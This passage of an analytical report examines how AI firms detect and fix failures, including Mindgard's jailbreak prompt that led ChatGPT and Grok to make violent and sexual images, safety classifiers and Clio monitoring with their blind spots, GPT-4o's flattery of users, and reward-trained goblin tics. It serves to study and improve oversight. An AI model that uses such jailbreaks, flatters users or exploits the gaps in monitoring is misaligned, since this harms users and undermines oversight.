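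A hypothetical example shows how the two faults combine. Suppose the output check misses one forbidden picture in a hundred. If ordinary requests produce a forbidden picture once in 100,000 runs, users will see one in every ten million runs. If a particular prompt produces one in half of all runs, its users will see one in every 200 runs. If OpenAI then trained the model to mention the missing photo nine times out of ten, the rate for that prompt would fall to one in 2,000, but the output check would be no better at catching forbidden pictures from the next prompt. Improving only the output check would protect users from the worst pictures, but ChatGPT would still invent photos that nobody had sent.

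### The same prompt on Grok

Mindgard says the prompt and its variations also work on several other image generators. It discusses only Grok in detail, the chatbot used in the undressing trend in January. Mindgard found the problem on June 11, reported it to Grok's developer the next day and again received an automated reply. It published its findings on July 14.

On the same day, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that Grok had generated images of nude women and bloody body parts for Mindgard in response to a prompt that never explicitly asked for them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok refused every time. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and supplied a video of the prompt working the previous weekend. The developer, which Axios calls SpaceXAI, did not respond to a request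 for comment. Its terms of service warn that Grok may produce sexual or violent content if users enter suggestive language.

Both results can be correct. If the prompt works once in ten attempts on average, someone who tries it ten times will get only refusals about 35% of the time. Ten refusals would show only that the success rate is probably below 26%, and no number of refusals could disprove the claim that the prompt works "eventually". No one can check that claim unless Mindgard says how many attempts it made and how many succeeded.

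### Did the model choose the violence?

Garraghan told the BBC that the prompt did not specify a subject and that ChatGPT produced violent and sexual images of "its own volition". Mindgard repeated the claim in its July account and argued that the images show a tendency that training leaves in the model and safeguards only hide. Nightingale wrote that the artificial pictures are connected to real ones.

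Online critics of the finding said the altered wording invited something disturbing, even though it named no subject. One argued that a person who received the same message with the attachment missing would not imagine anything pleasant either. Some also dismissed the report as marketing. Mindgard's defenders pointed out that the original viral prompt had already produced dark pictures without describing what the photo showed.

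Mindgard's description of the prompt weakens its case. Garraghan called it "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction", but in its July account the company called it a jailbreak and almost a "skeleton key". A prompt that works by steering a model past its rules doesn't reliably show what the model would draw without that steering. The defenders' argument has a similar weakness, because the original prompt did more than ask for a restoration.

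Mindgard found that ChatGPT's images resembled real crime photos, while Grok's looked more like horror films and professional erotic photography. Garraghan suggested to Axios that the difference could come from the pictures each company used in training, but it could also come from later training, the products' standing instructions, or filters that catch some styles more often than others. Mindgard published only a few examples for each model and no counts, so the size of the difference is also uncertain.

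A violent picture is also weak evidence of which pictures were in the training data. An image model can combine things it learned separately. OpenAI allows graphic content in some historical and news contexts, so its model presumably needs some ability to draw injuries. The disagreement is about how often the model draws them when nothing in the request suggests injury.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

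Researchers could answer this by varying only the wording. They would use one version of the model, start a new chat for every run, attach no photo and have graders judge the pictures without seeing the prompts. The table shows the results each side should expect.

| Request | Violent or sexual images if the model tends towards them by itself | Violent or sexual images if the wording invites them |
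|---|---|---|
| Plain request to restore a photo | Common | Rare |
| Mindgard's version | Common | Common |
| Mindgard's version, changed to suggest a cheerful photo | Fairly common | Rare |

The plain request is the most important one. It should first leave out the ban on questions and then include it, because a model that always mentions the missing photo would otherwise produce no pictures to grade. A request for a picture of anything would provide a baseline. If violent images were more common with the missing photo than with the baseline, the idea of a damaged old photo might be leading the model towards them.

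With about 300 pictures for each wording, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 5%. If none of the 300 pictures from the plain request were violent or sexual, the true rate would probably be below 1%, which would be strong evidence against Mindgard's explanation. The researchers could also show the wordings to a few hundred people and ask what kind of photo they would expect. If most people expected something gruesome, the critics would be right that the model had interpreted the request much as a person would.

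OpenAI can best run this experiment because it can also count the pictures its safeguards block. Outsiders see only the pictures that get through, so they could mistake a change in the filters for a change in the model. The result would also help OpenAI choose a fix. If the prompt's wording causes the violence, it may be enough to handle missing photos properly and strengthen the output check. But if the model tends to produce violent pictures whenever a request leaves the subject open, other harmless-looking prompts will produce them too.

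Nobody has published a failure rate for either the viral prompt or Mindgard's version. The pictures people shared cannot be used to estimate one, because people were most likely to post the strangest results. Even a small test would help. Malwarebytes cites an earlier test in which Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts, enough to estimate the true rate for prompts of that kind at roughly 70% to 90%.

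## How companies notice a trend and what they do about it

OpenAI had two early warnings about the missing-photo prompt, a public trend and a report from Mindgard, but confirmed new safeguards only after the BBC contacted it. Companies can hear about a trend like this from outside or find it in their own traffic, either by counting failures they already know how to recognize or by looking for groups of similar requests. Looking for groups may reveal a failure nobody has defined yet.

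### Classifiers and human reviewers

Classifiers can label a model's outputs as well as users' requests. If a viral template starts producing gore, a classifier for violent pictures can detect the increase even if nobody at the company has heard of the template. But if a user's photo is missing and the model invents a man with a fish's head, that classifier would not count the picture, because it breaks no rule. The company would need a separate classifier for pictures invented in this way.

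Classifiers also miss some of what they are meant to catch. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a second model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The two measures correlated at 0.71 when averaged over groups of similar conversations. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged advice on résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. These results depend on the second model's ratings being correct, and Claude did not necessarily do what the user wanted in the conversations the classifiers missed.

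A classifier that misses most failures can still reveal a sudden rise in them. If it always catches 31% of failures and they become ten times as common, its count also goes up tenfold. It misses the rise when a trend consists mainly of failures it doesn't catch, for example because the prompt spread in a language it handles badly.

Human reviewers understand context better, but Tamkin and colleagues point out that users send millions of messages a day, too many for people to read. Reading them also invades users' privacy and can distress the reviewers. The BBC report on MyJoyOnline quotes Nightingale, who found the violent ChatGPT images for Mindgard, as saying they had left him "shaken, and in tears".

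Companies therefore mostly use people to check what software has flagged. For biological risks in ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses human reviewers alongside models with extensive knowledge of biology, and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. Anthropic also has investigators who look for organized abuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include hacking, fraud and surveillance. These investigators look for people with a harmful purpose, and most people who join a prompt trend don't have one.

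### Grouping conversations with Clio

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for, without having staff read the conversations. It works in five steps.

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software computes simpler attributes, such as the number of messages.
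2. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts them into groups. It assigns each answer to the nearest of a fixed number of center points, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. A model looks at examples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
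4. Clio arranges the groups, of which there can be thousands, under broader headings.
5. Staff explore the result on a map, which they can color by the size of each group, its growth rate or its classifier scores.

To protect privacy, Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any group whose summary still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of Clio's privacy, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum size.

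In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024, so a daily run would have cost less than $18,000 a year. If each group must contain at least 50 conversations, a prompt would have to appear in at least one conversation in 2,000 to form its own group in a sample of that size. A prompt found in one conversation in a million would probably not be in the sample. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a problem is absent.

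For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and lets a few authorized employees trace results to accounts. In one such run, investigators found many accounts using an identical, complex prompt structure for sexual role-play, concluded that the accounts were coordinated, and removed them. A viral trend would look much the same on the map, because many accounts would suddenly send nearly the same request. Staff would need to examine the accounts to tell the two apart. Clio also grouped some abusive requests that a search for matching text would have missed, which is useful for spotting trends because people reword and translate the prompts they copy.

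Anthropic used Clio to watch for unexpected problems after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections. As a result, it refined its safeguards and removed some accounts. These examples mostly concern what users were trying to do, however, and a request's popularity does not show whether the model answered it badly. A growing group of conversations labelled "restore an old photo" would have looked harmless in May 2026. To see the fault, somebody would have had to look at the pictures or use Clio to check whether each user had attached a photo. Google's researchers likewise needed the press and social media to identify which groups of Nano Banana conversations were trends.

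Anthropic has since renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three outside institutions (research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and the evaluation organization METR) designed their own studies and ran them through the tool. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers that Clio tends to overstate harm. Its instructions favor clear descriptions of harmful behavior, and Claude usually finds something to criticize if asked for a problem in every conversation. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, so a group that doubles in size between two weeks may reflect a new way of dividing the data rather than a trend. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with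 fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the groups to understand what each category contains. A company that suspects a trend could use Clio to discover the prompt template, then build a classifier to count its uses.

Privacy protection may make the published results less useful for spotting trends, because it can remove the distinctive wording that would let an outsider recognize a viral template. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed, but they did link one group to a popular open-source project through distinctive phrases in the group's description. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group and make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases.

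### Complaints, researchers and the press

Users can report faults that no classifier covers, but only if they notice and mind them. They may even rate a fault highly, as ChatGPT's users did with flattery. Social media posts often include the exact prompt, which the company's staff can then run. The prompt-sharing button that OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT Images 2.5 could in principle let the company count how often people run a shared prompt, although many will still copy the text elsewhere.

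Outside researchers can give a company variations of a prompt and a working example, but they cannot see the traffic or the blocked outputs, and their report has to reach someone who can act on it. Journalists know even less about the system, but their requests for comment before publication usually reach a person and come with a deadline.

Companies can offer bounties to outsiders who find faults, under rules that define which faults count. Twitter's bounty for its cropping model attracted useful entries, but Twitter held it nearly a year after users had exposed the problem. Bounties can also attract criminals. According to Anthropic, one attacker claimed to have collected software bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. The attacker apparently read bounty submissions to prepare attacks.

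### What safety documents reveal about monitoring

In its safety document for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI says it has expanded its live and after-the-fact monitoring, runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, and has studied how harm arises in real use. The document does not mention viral prompts, the share of traffic OpenAI monitors, or how long staff take to notice a rise. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the equivalent document from April 2026, described the monitoring in almost the same words shortly before the missing-photo trend. OpenAI's monitoring may have detected that trend early, but outsiders cannot know.

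Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (February 2026) lists red-teaming, safety filters and evaluations by staff outside the development team. It does not describe monitoring of live use, and refers readers to the underlying language model's card for more on safety. Popular requests did influence one test, in which people compared the new model's pictures with other models' on popular uses of two earlier image models, to make sure quality had not dropped. Such a test could catch a trend prompt that had stopped working well, but it would probably miss a rare harmful picture. The Google Pics app began using a newer Google image model, Nano Banana 2.1, on November 16, according to *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026).

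How xAI monitors Grok's images is less clear. The company says it acts against abusive accounts, but outsiders were still finding gaps in July. Garraghan told Axios that Mindgard's technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of real people, which X had promised in January to stop Grok from producing. He did not claim to have done this with Grok.

### Blocking, filtering and new instructions

The quickest targeted response is to block the prompt. The company adds the text, or a classifier trained to recognize similar requests, to the checks that run before the model. Blocking the exact text affects almost no other users, but people can get around it by changing a word. A broader block stops more variations but also more harmless requests, such as those from people who actually want an old photo restored.

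If a million people each run a prompt that fails once in a hundred runs, and the company blocks 95% of those runs, the other 50,000 will still produce about 500 failures. That number may then grow, because people copy the versions of the prompt that get past the block.

Filtering outputs takes longer to set up if the company needs a new classifier, but it works however the prompt is worded. Its success varies with the type of content. In OpenAI's test of the Sunburst model with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the prompts for sexual content and let through unsafe images for 0.52%. That is a catch rate of about 99.4% among prompts that were either blocked or led to an unsafe image. For prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, they blocked 10.2% and let through unsafe images for 2.86%, a catch rate of only about 78%. The true rates may be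 lower, since some blocked prompts might have produced harmless images.

Filters can also block harmless pictures that ordinary users request. At OpenAI's volume of 3 billion images a week, a filter that wrongly blocked one harmless picture in 1,000 would block about 3 million of them every week. Applying a strict filter only to requests that resemble the trend would reduce these errors, but the company would again have to recognize every variation.

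A company can change a model's behavior within hours by editing its system prompt, the model's standing instructions. This was OpenAI's first response when GPT-4o became too flattering. But the new instruction applies to everyone, including people who liked the old behavior or need it. It may also fail to change the model's behavior. In one car-wash experiment, instructions that worked perfectly on their own failed every time inside a longer prompt. Even when an instruction works, the underlying tendency remains and can show up wherever the instruction is missing.

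### Withdrawing, rolling back and retraining

Withdrawing a feature is the most reliable way to stop a failure, and a company that can switch the feature off can do so faster than it can build a good filter. But withdrawal also affects the most people. When Google paused Gemini's pictures of people in 2024, it blocked harmless portraits as well as historically inaccurate ones. A partial limit affects fewer people but leaves gaps. X's limit, for example, did not cover paying users or Grok's separate app and website.

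A rollback replaces the model with its previous version. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to do this with GPT-4o. Users lose whatever the update had improved, and software that depends on the new version may stop working properly. A rollback does not help if the previous version has the same fault, which is likely when a trend exposes something that nobody had tried before.

Retraining is the slowest response and the only one that changes the model's underlying tendency. The company has to create examples of the right behavior, train the model on them and test it again. The examples don't have to come from users' conversations. Willison quotes an Anthropic employee as saying that the company used Clio to find the topics on which Claude refused too often, then hired people to write training data on those topics and generated synthetic data as well.

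Retraining can fix the model's response to the famous prompt and little else, or it can cause new faults, as it did with Gemini's historical images. The company also has to know what caused the behavior, or it may train the fault back into the next model.

### Tracing ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published in April 2026, describes how the company found out why its models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit appeared in ordinary replies rather than as part of a prompt trend, but the investigation shows the work needed to trace complaints to a cause.

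After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few creatures mentioned in its replies asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. A grader looking at single replies would have had little reason to object, because any one of them could seem charming. Staff noticed the pattern when they counted the words across many conversations, and even then it did not seem alarming.

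Users and staff noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. This time OpenAI compared groups of users and found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among those who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy replies therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies.

The Nerdy setting's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared replies from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the replies that mentioned these creatures, so OpenAI had been rewarding the mentions without knowing it.

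OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without those instructions. OpenAI attributes this to developers reusing some of a model's replies as training examples, which can make a rewarded habit part of the model's general style. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

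This evidence is convincing but indirect. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without, and compare how often each mentions goblins. OpenAI's account does not include such a comparison, and GPT-5.5 could not provide one because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 but rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove it.

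### How fast companies acted

The table counts only product changes as actions, not apologies or explanations. It leaves out the strawberry, seahorse and car-wash questions because outsiders don't know whether any company changed a model in response to them.

| Episode | First public sign | First action | Type of action | Did the problem recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Within 15 hours of launch on March 23, 2016 | About 16 hours after launch | Withdrawal | A different fault on March 30 |
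| Twitter's photo cropping | September 18, 2020 | By May 2021, exact date unknown | Cropping limited in phone apps | Website not yet changed in September 2021 |
| Gemini's historical images | February 21, 2024 | February 22, 2024 | Feature paused | Unknown |
| AI Overviews | May 2024, exact date unknown | By May 30, 2024, exact date unknown | Filters and limits on use | Unknown |
| GPT-4o's flattery | April 2025, exact date unknown | April 27, 2025 | New system prompt, then rollback | Unknown |
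| ChatGPT's goblins | November 2025, exact date unknown | Mid-March 2026 | Personality setting withdrawn | Yes, in GPT-5.5 |
| Grok's undressing of people | December 2025, exact date unknown | January 8 or 9, 2026 | Feature limited to paying users | Yes, in February and March 2026 |
| ChatGPT's missing photo | By early May 2026 | By June 18, 2026, exact date unknown | Safeguards against the prompt | Yes, by July 2026 |

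Microsoft and Google each switched something off within about a day, Microsoft over Tay and Google over the Gemini images. OpenAI took three days from the start of the GPT-4o rollout. X took 10 or 11 days from the launch of Grok's editing feature, although the harm was far more serious than in the Gemini case and just as public. This suggests that the delay depended at least as much on the company's willingness to act as on its ability to detect the problem. OpenAI's long delay over the goblins is easier to excuse, because they were mostly harmless and the company had to find out where they came from.

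In the last three episodes, the company's first action left much of the fault in place, and the problem came back. This doesn't prove that narrow fixes usually fail, because the later history of three other episodes is unknown. The table also covers episodes that became famous. The public may never hear of a trend that a company stops within an hour, so the table probably makes companies look slower than they are.

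### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents collect news reports of such episodes and sort them by the kind of harm, making it easier to compare companies over several years. The AI Incident Database has an account of Tay. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also runs a monitor, and its entry on the Grok trend links to press articles and lists the groups affected and the types of harm.

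The entry also shows why researchers should check the original sources. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* has an AI-generated summary that gives a figure of around 3 million non-consensual images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million was for all sexualized images, with or without consent. The OECD discloses that AI wrote the summary and notes that the monitor's information does not represent its official views, but a reader who copies the headline will repeat the mistake.

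A database built from news reports can record a trend only after the press notices it, and it rarely includes how many times the prompt was run, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Companies could fill some of these gaps by adding the date of their first internal alert, the number of affected outputs and the result of a later test with reworded prompts.

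## Could sampled prompts have caught these failures?

Replaying real conversations can reveal a failure before release only if people have already sent the kind of prompt that triggers it, the failure happens often enough to appear in the sample, a grader can recognize it, and the company regards it as a failure. Williams and colleagues similarly divide a test's coverage into a sample-size problem and an auditing problem. A larger sample picks up rarer prompts and failures, but it doesn't provide a grader that can recognize a failure or change what a company is willing to release.

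### The episodes, case by case

The table applies the four conditions to the main episodes. "Probably" marks an inference from public accounts, because no company has published the records needed to check it. The other answers are based on companies' statements, published tests or what users showed publicly.

| Episode | Was the prompt in earlier traffic? | Would the failure have appeared in a sample? | Did a grader or test exist? | Would the company have counted it? |
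|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Probably not | Yes, if a tester used the phrase | Unknown | Yes |
| Twitter's photo cropping | Yes | Yes, with about 1,200 pairs | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini's historical images | Probably | Probably | Unknown | Yes |
| AI Overviews and rocks | Hardly ever | No | Probably | Yes |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes | Probably | No | Probably |
| Car-wash question | Probably not in those words | Yes, if someone asked it | Probably not | Unknown |
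| Grok's undressing of people | Probably, but the editing feature was new | Yes | Unknown | Probably not, for adults |
| Missing photo, odd pictures | Probably, in a plainer form | Unknown | Only for text answers | Probably |
| Missing photo, violent pictures | Probably not | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

With Grok, the answer depends on whether xAI would have counted the pictures as failures. It had no conversations from the new editing feature to replay, but its testers could have attached photos to the kind of request already familiar from undressing apps. Suppose they had found that two in five pictures were sexualized images of women, the lower of the two later estimates. That might not have stopped the launch, because when such pictures appeared in public, X first warned users and then kept the feature for paying users. This is an inference about a decision outsiders haven't seen, and documents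 from the lawsuits may refute it. xAI would presumably have counted sexualized pictures of children as failures, and these were common enough to appear in a modest sample.

The flattering GPT-4o update is the clearest case of a failure missed for lack of a grader. Ordinary conversations triggered the flattery, so almost any sample would have contained suitable prompts, but none of OpenAI's deployment tests measured sycophancy. Replay suits this kind of fault because it produces an old and a new reply to the same message, and a grader can judge which one flatters the user more. If the new reply were more flattering in 60% of pairs, a test of about 200 pairs would detect the difference 80% of the time.

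Somebody would still have had to think of checking for flattery. OpenAI's later audit for unlisted misbehavior might have found it without anyone naming it first, but the audit's only known success is finding calculator hacking. The grader would also have to be independent of users' approval, which made OpenAI's A/B tests misleading and still influences the product. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the software that chooses a model for each request is trained partly on which responses users prefer.

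Whether sampled prompts could have caught the missing-photo failure depends mainly on whether earlier traffic contained the prompt. People surely forgot to attach files before May 2026, so earlier traffic probably included plain requests to restore a missing photo. But the viral version also told the model to create an image and ask no questions, and few people would have written that by accident.

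OpenAI's July replay also included only text, so it would have missed this failure, which is a picture. The study published in June left out conversations with attachments, but that would not have excluded users who forgot to attach the photo.

Recognizing the violent pictures would have been easier for OpenAI than finding prompts that produced them. OpenAI already had a rule against such pictures. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a reprint of the BBC's report, the company also had automated systems and human reviewers to look for harmful material. But it probably had no sample of the prompts that produced these pictures.

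### When the prompts change and the model does not

Suppose one message in a million is a particular prompt, and the prompt fails once in 1,000 runs. It causes one failure per billion messages. A million replayed messages would include the prompt about once and produce 0.001 failures on average. A company would need to replay three billion messages for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A tester who already knew the prompt would need only 3,000 runs for the same chance.

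If the prompt then goes viral and makes up 1% of messages, it causes one failure per 100,000 messages, which is 10,000 times the old rate with no change to the model. A million replays of that week's conversations would show about ten failures. The failure would be twice as common as OpenAI's floor of 1 in 200,000, but the public would already have seen it.

More generally, let s be the trend's share of traffic, p its elicitation probability and r the failure rate of all other requests. The overall failure rate is

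(1 − s) × r + s × p

In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, OpenAI used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast that the new model would violate the company's harassment policy in 46.6 of every 100,000 replies. The observed rate was 63.4, so the forecast was fairly good, and closer than the revised forecast of 36.5 that OpenAI filed in April.

If a trend made up 5% of messages and drew a harassing reply once in 100 runs, an accurate forecast would have been 0.95 × 46.6 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 94 per 100,000. Even a perfect replay of the old conversations could not have produced that forecast, because the trend was not in them.

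Eshra and colleagues treat the probability of failure as depending on both the model and the prompt distribution. They argue that a well-aligned model should keep severe behavior rare under every prompt distribution their method can generate. This standard is stricter than a low average failure rate, and it suits trends better because a trend can turn an obscure prompt into a large share of traffic. Testers can't try every possible mix of prompts, so they have to decide which ones to run more often than their current share of traffic would suggest.

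### Five ways to spend a million runs

The table shows how a company might allocate a million runs under each of five designs. The allocations are hypothetical.

| Design | Allocation | Best at finding | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform replay | 1,000,000 messages, one run each | Common failures and their rates | Prompts nobody has sent yet |
| Many runs of fewer prompts | 1,000 prompts, 1,000 runs each | Rare failures of known prompts | Every prompt left out |
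| Reworded families | 1,000 requests, 25 wordings each, 40 runs per wording | Failures that depend on wording | Failures that are rare in every wording |
| Archive of past trends | 1,000 old templates, 1,000 variations each | Old failures that return | New kinds of trend |
| Missing or contradictory inputs | 10,000 faulty requests, 100 runs each | Invented answers | Failures on complete requests |

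Uniform replay is the only one of these designs that directly estimates how often a model will fail in real use. It succeeded in predicting the direction of large changes, and Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates, across 60 forecasts for three releases. But some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, so any method that roughly separates common failures from rare ones will get a high correlation. A forecast of no change from the previous model would probably do well too.

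**Running fewer prompts many times each** can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Angell and colleagues got harmful replies to fewer requests from Llama-3.1-8B than from Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples per request, the order reversed. A company with access to the model's weights could avoid many of these runs by using importance sampling. But the test doesn't cover trends that start from a prompt outside the chosen set.

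The evidence on **rewording** is the most relevant to trends, at least for text. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Angell and colleagues estimated a 1.3 in 10 million chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful reply. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimate was 28%. A tester who ran the original wording 1,000 times would have had about one chance in 7,700 of seeing a harmful reply. Running each rewording 40 times, also 1,000 runs in total, would almost certainly have produced one.

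The benefit is sometimes smaller. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the worst rewording failed in only 1.4 of every 1,000 runs, so 40 runs of it would have missed the failure about 95% of the time.

A crowd also produces far more than 25 wordings. If a share F of all possible wordings has a risk of failure at or below a chosen level, the chance that at least one of n random wordings exceeds that level is 1 − F^n. Suppose 1% of wordings are dangerous and each of those causes a failure 28% of the time. A set of 25 wordings will include a dangerous one only 22% of the time, however often the tester runs each of them. A thousand wordings run once each would expose the failure about 94% of the time, with the same number of runs as 25 wordings run 40 times each. The public evidence for image generators is much more limited because Mindgard published no counts.

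Nobody appears to have published a test of an archive of past trends. The nearest evidence comes from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of past failures. It predicted the direction of large changes much less reliably than replay did.

Scores on such collections also don't measure how often models fail in real use. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, one version of GPT-5 scored 65.3% on threatening harassment, a failure rate of about 35%, in a test OpenAI had built around cases its models handled poorly. In real use, graders flagged harassment in about 32 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5 Thinking. The versions and categories differ, but most of the roughly thousandfold gap must come from the choice of difficult prompts.

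An archive would still help check whether an old fault has returned, as the missing-photo fault did in July. A company could test whether an archive can also predict new faults by building one from trends before 2026 and running it on the models that failed that year.

### Removing the picture on purpose

Researchers were testing models with missing inputs before the photo trend began. One of OpenAI's slides at the GPT-5 launch in August 2025 included a result labeled "CharXiv missing image", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. CharXiv is a set of questions about charts in scientific papers.

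In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (March 2026) removed the pictures from visual questions in 20 categories and gave the questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On average, the models confidently described details of the absent pictures more than 60% of the time. Adding the kind of instructions testers often use raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) later found that 14 models gave confident answers without relevant visual evidence at rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. If a prompt fails 60% of the time, five tries will expose the fault about 99% of the time.

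These experiments tested models that read pictures rather than generate them, so they are only indirect evidence about ChatGPT's invented photos. But they gave OpenAI a good reason to run similar tests on its image generator, and a few dozen runs to start would have taken little effort. Testers might still have missed the version of the failure that went viral if their prompts had left out the instruction not to ask questions.

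Ordinary tests can hide this fault. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks without the images. A grader that checks only whether the answer is right would therefore often pass a model that had received no image. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell, so telling a model that the image is missing changes the behavior the test is supposed to measure.

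*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that models get no practice in noticing absent or mismatched pictures because their training data never contain them. On this account, a model answers as if it had been given the picture most likely to accompany the question in its training data, and pictures tend to enter those data because they are noteworthy. Results from *Mirage* fit this explanation. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose absent scans and skin photos, it reported diseases more often than normal findings.

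If image generators fill gaps in the same way, it would be unsurprising for them to respond to a missing photo with dramatic pictures, and they could have produced Mindgard's images without a special tendency toward violence. This is speculation until somebody tests it on an image generator.

Tests with **contradictory inputs** still find faults in strong models. The best evidence is a set of deliberately difficult requests with a hidden impossibility, such as refueling an electric car. Even the strongest model mishandled nearly half of them.

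No published study seems to compare all five designs using the same number of runs, but a mixture looks better than using every run for uniform replay. If a replay finds no failures, cutting it from a million messages to 500,000 raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate only from 3 to 6 in a million. The other 500,000 runs could test 500 kinds of request with 1,000 variations each, including some with missing or contradictory inputs.

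### The argument over gradual release

Williams and colleagues argue that representative sampling can forecast how models will behave in ordinary use. OpenAI points out that the method's coverage grows with computing power, whereas hand-written tests require people to think of each problem. A company can also check the forecasts by publishing its expected rates before release and comparing them with what happens. The argument is strong for faults such as flattery, which affect common requests, but much weaker for the question about eating rocks, because Google sampled real queries and still missed it. The audit in OpenAI's study also searched only for new kinds of misalignment, not for new kinds of forbidden content.

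The argument for gradual release is that developers can learn what users will do only from users themselves. Liz Reid made that point about users for Google after the errors in AI Overviews, and OpenAI made it after the GPT-4o update. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024), a post for the research organization GovAI, gives gradual release good support, though it does not defend the practice itself. Chan argues that real conditions vary too much for exhaustive testing and that users often find prompts evaluators never tried. For example, people got around GPT-4's safeguards shortly after its release. Some surprises are pleasant, such as the discovery after GPT-3's release that prompting it to reason in steps greatly improved its results on many tasks.

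However, a small release is unlikely to reveal the next trend. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5. If each partner had sent 1,000 requests, a prompt that makes up one message in a million would have had only an 18% chance of appearing at least once. Two hundred partners are also too few to start a viral trend among themselves.

A larger staged release can limit the harm even if it doesn't reveal failures any sooner. Suppose 1% of users have the new model when a trend reaches a million runs, and the prompt fails once in 1,000 runs. The new model will then produce about ten failures instead of 1,000, which may be enough for the company to notice. The company still has to be willing to stop the release and to look for the right thing, which OpenAI didn't do in its trial of the flattering GPT-4o.

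Others hold that **the public should not serve as testers**. Oregon makes a version of this argument in its lawsuit over Grok, claiming that offering the chatbot with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful practice. Britain's AI Security Institute also aims to help developers strengthen security before they release models, according to Capital FM. The best argument for this position is that public testing can harm people who never chose to use the product. Unlike someone who asks a search engine whether to eat rocks, many of the women in Grok's edited photos had not asked it for anything, and releasing the feature to fewer users would not have obtained their consent.

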